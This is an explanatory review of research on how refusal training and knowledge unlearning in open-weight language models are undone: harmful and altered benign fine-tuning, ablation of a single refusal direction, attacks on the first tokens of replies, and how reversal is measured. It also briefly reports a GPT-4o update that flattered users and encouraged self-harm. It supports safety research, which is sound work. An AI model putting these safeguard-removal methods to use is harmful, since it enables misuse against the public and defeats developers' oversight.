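# Tamper resistance of refusal behavior and of removed knowledge in open-weight language models

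## Two kinds of safeguard and how their reversal is measured

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an interface the developer controls. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), publishing the weights means that users can switch off any filter outside the model, nobody can monitor use centrally, and copies keep circulating even if the developer wants to withdraw the model. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight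 model that had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

Once a model's weights are published, its only protection is what the developer built into them, and anyone who has the weights can try to remove it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "tampering" to mean changes to a model's weights or to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Few developers publish tests of what their models do after such changes. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that the leading open-weight developers rigorously evaluate their models with the safeguards removed.

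### Pretraining, fine-tuning and adapters

In pretraining, the developer trains a language model on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that most of a model's core knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of examples, chosen to shape the model for a particular purpose, and usually makes much smaller adjustments to the weights. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) put the typical learning rate, which scales each adjustment, at 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining.

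Both kinds of training proceed in steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them and updates the weights once. A hundred steps with ten examples per batch therefore expose the model to a thousand examples, so step counts and example counts are not interchangeable.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training two narrow matrices whose product it adds to them. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, while matrices of 1,000 by 10 and 10 by 1,000 have only 20,000 in total. Developers use LoRA for ordinary customization, and Hossain and colleagues list it among the methods that have made tampering easier.

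### Declining, hiding and not knowing

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the harmless question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Suppose a developer wants a model never to give the answer, which is 1948. Refusal training would fine-tune the model to decline the question. The model's weights may still contain the year, but the training makes the model less likely to state it.

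Alternatively, the developer can try to ensure that the model doesn't know the date, either by excluding every document that contains it from pretraining (data filtering) or by further training meant to remove it (unlearning). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the reason for preferring this approach: a user who gets past a model's refusals gains little if the model lacks the knowledge.

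There is a third possibility, and much of the research on unlearning turns on it. The model no longer produces the right year, perhaps guessing at random between the two, yet 1948 is still in the weights. The knowledge is suppressed and not removed. Deeb and Roger make the distinction exact with a counterfactual. Imagine that the organization had started in 1949 and that the developer had run the same pretraining and the same unlearning. If unlearning truly removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. With θ for the weights before unlearning, U for the unlearning process and Y for the correct answer, the condition is

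I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The condition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. No one can calculate this quantity directly for a real model, so researchers look for indirect evidence: they attack the model and see what comes back.

Ordinary questioning can't show whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed, since a model that still stores a fact can give the same wrong reply as one that never learned it. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or suppress it, and count training a model to reply "I don't know" as suppression. They also review findings that many methods intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it in practice. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a level between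 suppression and removal, at which unlearning has weakened the knowledge but an attacker can still recover part of it.

Probing a model's activations can reveal knowledge that its answers hide, but a probe that finds nothing is only weak evidence that someone with the weights cannot restore the knowledge by retraining. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, built a probe that reads from the activations which of several candidate answers a model recognizes as correct. On questions that a model had learned to answer wrongly on purpose, the probe still picked out the right answer with an accuracy of 0.85, against 0.30 for questions that the model did not know. After unlearning, recognition fell to the level of unknown questions. Dingeto calls this erasure, meaning that no prompt, password or trigger brings the answer back while the weights stay unchanged, and accepts that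 light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues instead that existing methods suppress the output but leave the knowledge in the hidden representations. Deeb and Roger also point out that probes can fail on unlearned models from which cleverly worded prompts still extract answers.

### What counts as tamper resistance

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definition of tamper resistance and introduces TAR, a defense applied to both refusal and knowledge removal. In the definition, a developer releases a model with a safeguard, and an attacker has the weights and a limited computing budget, for example enough for 500 fine-tuning steps. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if a chosen safety score remains high after a broad range of strong attacks within that budget. The budget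 is well below the compute needed for pretraining, because an attacker with that much compute could train an unprotected model from scratch.

The definition also requires that the model stay useful. Overwriting the weights with random noise would make a model extremely resistant to tampering but worthless, so Tamirisa and colleagues require a high score for general ability alongside the safety score. Hossain and colleagues apply a similar condition to attacks. In their main comparison, an attack counts only if it lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. When they dropped this limit, some attacked models looked very harmful because they were willing to comply, but they had lost much of the competence that would make compliance dangerous.

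The strength of a tamper-resistance claim depends on the attacks used to test it and their budget. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial examples, whereas independent testers have found that the best defenses withstand several hundred steps. Even several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes earlier retests of two defenses in which changing the random seed, prompt template or fine-tuning data was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

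### The yardsticks for refusal and for knowledge

Researchers usually measure refusal by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. This rate depends heavily on what the judge accepts as an answer. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a claimed 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found the replies generally empty or incoherent. They then compared automatic judges with human raters on 1,361 replies. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases overrated the attacks by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

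Their own measure, StrongREJECT, also asks whether the reply is of any use:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a cooperative reply with no usable content. A reply rated 0.5 for specificity and 1 for convincingness scores 0.75. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, and every model scored above 0.74 under its most damaging attack. The score combines willingness with ability, but it requires only modest ability, because Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model no longer refuses but poor evidence that it has specialist knowledge.

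Researchers commonly measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test by Li and colleagues. Experts wrote its questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while Tamirisa and colleagues give 3,668. The questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous information, because publishing questions about the dangerous information itself would help attackers. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They don't treat a high score as proof of danger, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence.

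Attack success rate and WMDP accuracy measure different things and have different floors, so a 30-point gain on one has no equivalent on the other. In experiments by Tamirisa and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with ordinary refusal training, scored 70.5% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. Training to decline harmful requests had not kept it from choosing correct answers. Conversely, a model ignorant of biology could comply with every harmful request and give only wrong answers. Its attack success rate would be 100% under a judge that looks only for refusals, but it would score about 25% on WMDP by guessing.

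### The recovered fraction

A partial remedy is to ask how much of the safeguard's effect an attack has undone:

recovered fraction = (score after attack − score before attack) / (undefended score − score before attack)

All three scores come from the same test, and the undefended score is that of the same model without the safeguard. A value of 0 means that the attack had no effect, and a value of 1 means that it returned the model to its undefended score. Tamirisa and colleagues report the numbers needed for RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. The accuracies after attack are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. The last two columns are calculated from the reported numbers.

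| WMDP subject | Before attack | After attack | Undefended | Recovered fraction | After attack / undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 31.2% | 64.9% | 70.5% | 86% | 92% |
| Chemical security | 27.5% | 46.0% | 47.8% | 91% | 96% |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 42.2% | 46.4% | 75% | 91% |

The attacks gained fewer than 19 points in chemistry and almost 34 in biology, but they reversed a larger share of unlearning's effect in chemistry because the model had less chemistry knowledge to lose. The last column is close to Deeb and Roger's Recovery Rate, which divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. That ratio overstates the attack's success because it does not subtract the starting score. If unlearning had lowered a model's biosecurity score to 25% and no attack could raise it, the model would still have a Recovery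 Rate of 35%.

The recovered fraction is meaningless when the safeguard barely worked before the attack. For example, one of the other methods that Tamirisa and colleagues tested left the model's chemistry score at 50.0%, above the undefended 47.8%. The fraction can also exceed 1 if the fine-tuning data teach the model something new. For refusal, the undefended score is harder to obtain because it requires an equally capable version of the model that has never had refusal training. In an invented example, if such a version answered 95% of harmful requests and an attack raised the protected model's rate from 5% to 80%, the recovered fraction would be 75/90, or 83%. The fraction puts the extent of reversal for both safeguards on one scale, but the steps, examples, computing time or expertise that the reversal required must be reported alongside it.

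### The wrapper hypothesis

In 2023, Jain and colleagues proposed an explanation for why a few hundred training steps can undo a safeguard. They studied small, artificial models so that they could know exactly which abilities were present. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely deletes an ability and more often adds a thin, localized change on top, which they call a wrapper.

Their main experiment used a small model that they had pretrained to count letters in a string, among other tasks. They fine-tuned it to count only the letter b, and in some runs they arranged the data so that b always occurred exactly once more often than a. The model could then answer correctly by counting the a's, as it already could, and adding one. Several tests suggested that it did something like this. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count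 a's. The number of a's could often still be recovered from the activations with a simple probe. Retraining on the original task brought the ability back within 100 to 1,000 iterations where pretraining had included plenty of practice with b, and after about 3,000 where it had not. A comparison model that had started out counting b's took 4,500.

In a further experiment, closer to natural language, Jain and colleagues pretrained models on simple children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Under one version of this training, twists fell to 12% of stories, the same share as in a control model that had seen no twist stories in pretraining. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. The fine-tuned model reached 56% after 30 iterations and 69% after 300, compared with 31% and 44% for the control, which had caught up by 3,000. The percentages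 are erratic (another version went from 88% to 50% and back up to 75%), so the early lead deserves more weight than any single value. Without a control that never had the ability, researchers can't tell whether a model is recovering an old ability or quickly learning a new one. Deeb and Roger raise this objection to tests that only count the steps to relearning.

Refusal training and unlearning both take place after pretraining, so the same explanation could cover both. That would be unsurprising for refusal training, which aims to change what a model does with its knowledge, but it would mean that unlearning had missed its goal. If the hypothesis is right, short fine-tuning should restore the lost behavior, and fine-tuning on some of the unlearned facts should bring back others that the attacker never supplied. Edits that teach the model nothing, such as deleting a few neurons, could also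 work. A model that never saw the hazardous material should behave like the control in the story experiment and learn the material only as fast as the attacker can teach it. Whether any of this holds for models with billions of weights is an empirical question. Jain and colleagues' own results give some reason for caution, since higher learning rates sometimes changed the underlying computation as well.

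## Refusal training undone by a few harmful examples

### The experiments of 2023

In October 2023, two research groups reported that brief fine-tuning on harmful examples removed most of the refusals from chat models that had undergone extensive safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI would fine-tune a private copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples that a customer uploaded.

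The researchers trained each model for five passes on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with replies that complied. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share rated 5.

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Ten examples also raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate from 0.3% to 50.0% in five fine-tuning steps. Llama's rate reached about 80% with 50 examples and stayed there with 100.

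The table shows the harmfulness rate before and after each kind of training. The starting rates differ because the researchers used different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) for different training data.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
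| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none harmful (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can limit some of the damage. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of safe behavior into the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose to only 23.0%. OpenAI could add safe examples to its customers' fine-tuning data, which Meta can't do once someone has downloaded Llama.

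In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked eight open-weight models of about 7 or 13 billion weights from five organizations. They fine-tuned every model on 100 harmful questions with answers, using about one hour on a single graphics processor. The original models gave violating answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 test questions, and the attacked models to between 98.0% and 99.5%. The amount of safety training data is known for seven of the eight models and ranged from 70,000 to 200,000 examples.

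On Llama-2-13B-Chat, 50 examples produced a violation rate of 93.0%, 100 produced 99.5% and 500 produced 100%. These rates are not directly comparable with the harmfulness rates in the table, because Yang and colleagues first checked whether the model refused and then reviewed the remaining replies by hand, whereas Qi and colleagues counted only replies with the worst rating. Two human raters graded the attacked model's replies and judged 76% extremely harmful and another 18% very harmful, so most of the violations were harmful replies and not just replies that lacked an opening apology.

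### Why so few examples suffice

Training on a harmful example teaches the model to answer that particular request, but also to comply with harmful requests in general. A hundred examples on different subjects have little in common except compliance, so their updates combine to strengthen it. The attacker therefore has to reverse only one tendency, rather than restore many separate facts as with removed knowledge.

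If this explanation is right, the effect should carry over to requests unlike those in the training data. Yang and colleagues tested this with 200 questions, all from three categories (illegal activity, hate speech and malware) that they had left out of training. The range of subjects in the training data made little difference. An automatic harmfulness score for the replies was 0.0138 when the 100 training examples came from two categories and 0.0153 when they came from ten.

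The training examples were all in English, yet the attacked Llama-2-13B-Chat gave violating answers to 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from just under 20% in each language. Each example was a single question and answer, but the model still gave unsafe replies at the second turn in 28 of 30 longer conversations.

The second part of the explanation is that the model already had the knowledge that makes its compliance useful to an attacker. It learned the content of its answers in pretraining, and refusal training did not remove it. The answers in Yang and colleagues' data averaged about 170 words, so 100 of them contain roughly 17,000 words, compared with trillions of tokens in pretraining. That is too little text to teach a model about three subjects that the answers don't cover.

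The experiment with obedience examples is stronger evidence. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations that trained a model to prioritize following instructions. None contained harmful material, and neither OpenAI's content filter nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. Training on them still raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate from 0% to 72.1%. Harmless conversations cannot have taught the model how to carry out the prohibited requests, so it must already have been able to produce those answers.

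Both results fit the wrapper hypothesis of Jain and colleagues, but they don't show where in the model the wrapper is or what it consists of. One line of research has traced refusal largely to a single direction in a model's activations. Another has looked at which parts of a reply change after refusal training.

### The first few tokens of a reply

A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with an apology most naturally continues as a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training relies on this, mainly changing the first few tokens of a reply and leaving the rest of the model's behavior on harmful requests much as it was.

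The researchers compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B with the base versions, which had pretraining but no safety training. Llama's chat version began its reply with one of two stock phrases for 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests, and Gemma's used a single phrase for 96.7%. They then forced the base models to begin their replies with a refusal phrase. Llama's harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A model with no safety training therefore behaves almost as safely as a trained one if it is given the opening words of a refusal.

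To find out whether safety training had actually taken this shortcut, they measured how far the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's at each position in a harmful reply. Let x be the request and y₁, y₂ and so on the tokens of a harmful answer that another model had written. The difference at position k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

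D(k) = Σ p_chat(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) × log [p_chat(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁)]

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary. D(k) is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. For both pairs of models, it was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as a model that had never had safety training did.

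Qi and colleagues illustrate the weakness with an extreme case. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If safety training reduces the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1, the product is 0 and the model looks perfectly safe, but it will produce the rest of the answer if anything gets it past the first token. In their experiments, supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer made Llama-2-7B-Chat continue harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and supplying 40 tokens raised this to 57.0%.

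They suggest that the usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. Developers often start with example answers written by people, who don't naturally write a reply that begins to help with a crime and then breaks off to refuse. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones. A model that already opens with a refusal will hardly ever produce the beginning of a harmful answer, so it gets almost no practice at stopping partway through one.

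The same measurements help explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. At each position, the fine-tuning loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token in the training example. The loss is 0.7 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 6.9 for one with a probability of 0.001. A safety-trained model assigns very low probabilities to the first few tokens of a compliant reply and much higher ones to later tokens, so the first few tokens produce the largest losses and the largest updates.

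When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 study, its predictions changed most at the start of the reply. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

With the base model's rate of 68.6% as a rough undefended score, the recovered fraction after six steps is (87.9 − 1.5) / (68.6 − 1.5), or about 1.3. It probably exceeds 1 because base models tend to continue a text instead of answering it, so the base model fails at some requests without refusing them. The attacked chat model had lost its refusals but could still follow instructions.

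In an experiment closer to a causal test, Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning objective so that it strongly limited changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens and only weakly limited changes for later tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 88.9% with the ordinary objective and 4.6% with the constrained one. For Gemma, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. Limiting changes to predictions for the opening tokens therefore preserved most of the refusal behavior. A company could use this objective in its own fine-tuning service, but it doesn't defend published weights, because whoever downloads them chooses the objective.

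### What deeper training gained

If safety training is weak because it affects only the first few tokens of a reply, one remedy is to extend its effect to later tokens. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples in which a reply begins with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples together with ordinary instructions to keep it useful. Afterward, the model's predictions differed from the base model's much further into a harmful reply than before.

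The deeper training worked well against attacks that don't change the weights. When the model was given 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Against an automated search for text that defeats refusal when added to a request, it fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. The model became only slightly less useful, with a judge preferring its answers to those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

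The gain was much smaller against fine-tuning. The model lost less of its safety than the original model did after fine-tuning on harmless data. It remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, although its attack success rate was lower than the original model's in several cases.

Concentrating refusal training on the first tokens makes an attacker's work easier, but this result suggests it isn't the only weakness. If it were, deeper training should have stopped harmful fine-tuning as effectively as it stopped the other attacks. It probably didn't because the fine-tuning loss covers every token in the training reply, so the attacker's examples also train the model against refusing later in a reply.

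Researchers have continued to work on depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that, across three models, suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total as standard training did. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 in the reply rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The paper uses this stronger suppression to explain why the models better resisted replies that an attacker had begun for them. Given the 2024 results, such resistance is weak evidence that a safeguard will survive a change to the weights.

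### Twenty-one models under a systematic search

The first studies each tried only a few training recipes on the early models of 2023. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, tests newer models much more broadly. Its main comparison covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, none with more than about 8 billion weights. They include base models, chat models and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attack.

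Six of the nine attacks fine-tune a model on harmful examples, in some cases using LoRA, translating the examples into French or adding text that encourages compliance. Two fine-tune it on harmless text. The remaining attack adjusts the numerical input the model receives along with a request and leaves the weights unchanged.

For each combination of a model and a fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 sets of training settings. The researchers discarded every trial that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its starting value, so a model that began at 45% could fall no lower than 40.5%. Among the remaining trials, they reported the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. They did not run this search for the attack on the input, because each run took about seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

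Every worst-case score exceeded 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. These are the best results of many attempts, so they reflect what a patient attacker can achieve rather than a typical first try. Still, all six attacks with harmful data worked well, with average scores between 0.76 and 0.84 across the 21 models. Plain fine-tuning of all the weights averaged 0.82, almost as high as the strongest attack.

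These attacks used 1,350 training examples, far more than the 10 to 100 in the early experiments, so the main comparison doesn't show that a handful would be enough for every newer model. Two smaller experiments suggest that the number of examples matters little. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an attack with 64 harmful examples reached a StrongREJECT score of about 0.63, and one with 3,000 reached about 0.7. Attacks with 64 examples on two larger models reached 0.86 (Qwen3-32B) and 0.93 (Llama-3-70B-Instruct), so larger size gave no visible protection.

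Comparing base and chat models provides a control that the 2023 studies lacked. After the harmful attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its base model both refused about 10% of harmful requests on average, so by this measure Meta's refusal training no longer had any effect. The pattern is less clear in the Qwen family. After the attacks, Qwen3-4B refused 15% of requests, compared with 9% for its base model, and its compliant answers were slightly less specific and convincing than the base model's.

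Defenses made very little difference. After an attack, most of the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about as often as the undefended model. The partial exception was TAR, which lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models with 8 billion weights. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

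These results depended heavily on the strength of the attack. In one experiment, the researchers weakened the LoRA attack to at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful, and tuned two of the defenses against it. Booster, a defense that tries to reduce what a model gains from each step of harmful training, then lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither defense kept any of the three models below 0.82. A test using only the weaker attack could therefore have made Booster look highly effective, even though someone with the weights has no reason to limit the steps or dilute the harmful data.

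### Refusal lost through harmless data

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on Alpaca and Dolly, datasets that developers use to improve a model's ability to follow instructions (last two rows of the table above). After one pass through the data, Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate had risen to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. The researchers suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness may make it less cautious.

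These public datasets do much less damage than harmful examples do, even though they are far larger than a set of 100 examples. TamperBench shows a similar gap. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.35 after the two attacks with harmless text and 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

A January 2026 preprint shows that harmless data can weaken refusal much more if someone alters it for that purpose. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) put a refusal phrase in front of correct answers to ordinary questions. Models trained on this data learned that a helpful reply can follow a refusal phrase. The team tested the method on 13 open-weight models and three closed ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe replies to a standard set of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 33.7%.

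Plain fine-tuning on the same 1,000 samples, without the added phrases, lowered that share only to 88.5%. The gap was larger for Gemma-2-2B, which fell from 100% to 33.9% with the altered samples and to 96.5% with the plain ones. It was smaller for Llama-3.3-70B, which fell to 46.5% with the altered samples and 67.3% with the plain ones. In one comparison, Qwen2-7B on another set of requests, plain fine-tuning did more harm than the altered data. Using random phrases in place of refusals had a weaker effect, so in most cases the specific link between apology and refusal mattered.

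The number of samples mattered far more than with harmful examples. In the two models where Guo and colleagues varied this number, 100 to 200 altered samples had a negligible effect, and the effect leveled off at about 1,000. More samples made Gemma-2-2B somewhat safer again, possibly because the extra training had impaired its ability to give any meaningful answer. Qi and colleagues had needed ten harmful examples to raise Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate to 50%. The two studies used different models and judges, but the contrast fits the earlier explanation that harmful examples train compliance with harmful requests directly, while harmless ones affect it only through something the two kinds of request have in common.

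These results also add to the first-tokens account. In the 2024 experiments, harmful fine-tuning replaced the opening refusal with a compliant opening. The models that Guo and colleagues trained still opened with a refusal phrase but often went on to give the harmful answer, so the opening no longer determined the rest of the reply. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases would have counted these replies as safe. Guo and colleagues avoided this mistake by judging the content with trained classifiers.

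This method is roundabout for an attacker who already has the weights, since harmful examples work with less data. It matters more to companies that offer fine-tuning as a service, because a filter for harmful training data would not reject any of its examples. The method also made some models, including the open-weight gpt-oss, markedly worse at an ordinary database task, although the Gemma-2 models largely kept their ability. Performance fell further on harder tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

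### Compliance without competence

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general ability along with its refusals, so one objection to these results is that the attacked models may comply with harmful requests but answer them poorly. If high harmfulness scores came mainly from damaged models, the ease of removing refusal would matter much less.

Hossain and colleagues found that attacks do damage a model's capabilities when the attacker doesn't try to preserve them. When they removed the 10% limit on capability loss, the full fine-tuning trial of Qwen3-8B with the highest StrongREJECT score cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Guessing would yield about 10%, since each question has ten options. Even raising the limit from 10% to 20% produced higher harmfulness scores, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

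The objection therefore holds for a harmfulness score reported alone, but it does not explain away the main result, because all 21 models exceeded 0.74 with the 10% limit in force. An attacker who checks for lost ability can discard the damaged versions and keep one that complies with harmful requests and retains most of its ability. In 2023, Yang and colleagues also found little loss of ability. They gave their eight models six tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages, reading and common sense, and no model's average fell by more than one point after the attack.

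A model that passes the 10% limit on MMLU-Pro loss has probably kept its general competence, but passing does not show what it can do in a specialist field. Hossain and colleagues compared MMLU-Pro with other tests across 48 combinations of model and attack. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. Scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, moved in the same direction but by less. Scores on a test of biology research skills showed no relation to MMLU-Pro scores.

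A less capable model can also look more resistant than it is. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. The two models refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10% respectively. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

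## Refusal removed by editing one internal direction

Fine-tuning away a model's refusals costs little, but the attacker must supply training examples and find settings that don't damage the model's other abilities. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that an attacker can skip the training. They found that refusal largely depends on a single direction in a model's activations, and they stopped chat models from refusing by suppressing it.

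### Activations and directions

For each token a language model processes, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, typically several thousand of them. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in this space is a pattern of change in which some numbers rise and others fall in fixed proportions. Many researchers believe that models represent concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness roughly as directions, so that how far the activations lie along a direction reflects how strongly the concept is present.

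To find the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, Arditi and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activations on the two kinds of request. In a hypothetical model with only two activations, the averages might be (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction runs along the first number. Suppressing it for a request with activations (5, 3) would change the 5 to 0 and leave the 3 alone. In a real model the direction combines thousands of numbers, but suppressing it still leaves almost everything else in the activations intact.

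### Suppressing the direction and adding it

A difference between averages shows only that the activations reflect harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on the direction by suppressing it and adding it in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. When they suppressed the direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, which indicates that refusal needs it. When they added the direction to the activations, the models refused even harmless requests, which indicates that it is enough to trigger refusal.

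Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found further support in attacks that leave the model unchanged. They studied four ways of rewording harmful requests to get past refusals, including automated searches and templates written by people. In three models, successful rewordings shifted the activations away from the harmful end of the refusal direction. When the researchers held the activations along this direction at their usual value for harmful requests, the same rewordings succeeded far less often. Prompts that look quite different therefore seem to work largely by weakening the same internal signal.

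The edit had little effect on general ability in most of the tests that Arditi and colleagues ran. The edited Llama-3-70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% for the original, and 90.8% instead of 91.2% on school mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell more consistently; this model's score dropped from 61.8% to 59.5%. Some TruthfulQA questions touch on subjects such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where refusal and accuracy may overlap. But in small early experiments, Yu and colleagues found that one version of the edit noticeably impaired performance, so they switched to another.

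The edit also doesn't always remove every refusal. When Yu and colleagues tested it on 400 harmful requests, it raised the attack success rate from 28.7% to 92.8% for Gemma-7B, but only from 10.4% to 53.3% for Llama-3-8B. These figures are averages over three automatic judges of harmfulness, so they aren't directly comparable with the StrongREJECT scores for fine-tuned models.

### An edit that teaches nothing

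Arditi and colleagues estimate that the edit costs under $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights. Fine-tuning was already cheap, so the edit helps attackers mainly by removing the need for training and for the compliant answers used in harmful fine-tuning. It still requires examples of harmful requests. Much of the skill in an attack lies in choosing training data and settings, so an attack without training is easier to automate.

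The edit does not train the model on any new text, so any hazardous information in the edited model's replies must already have been in the weights or in the user's prompt, as the wrapper hypothesis predicts for refusal training. The experiment in which ten harmless examples of obedience undid refusals is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because it did involve training on new text.

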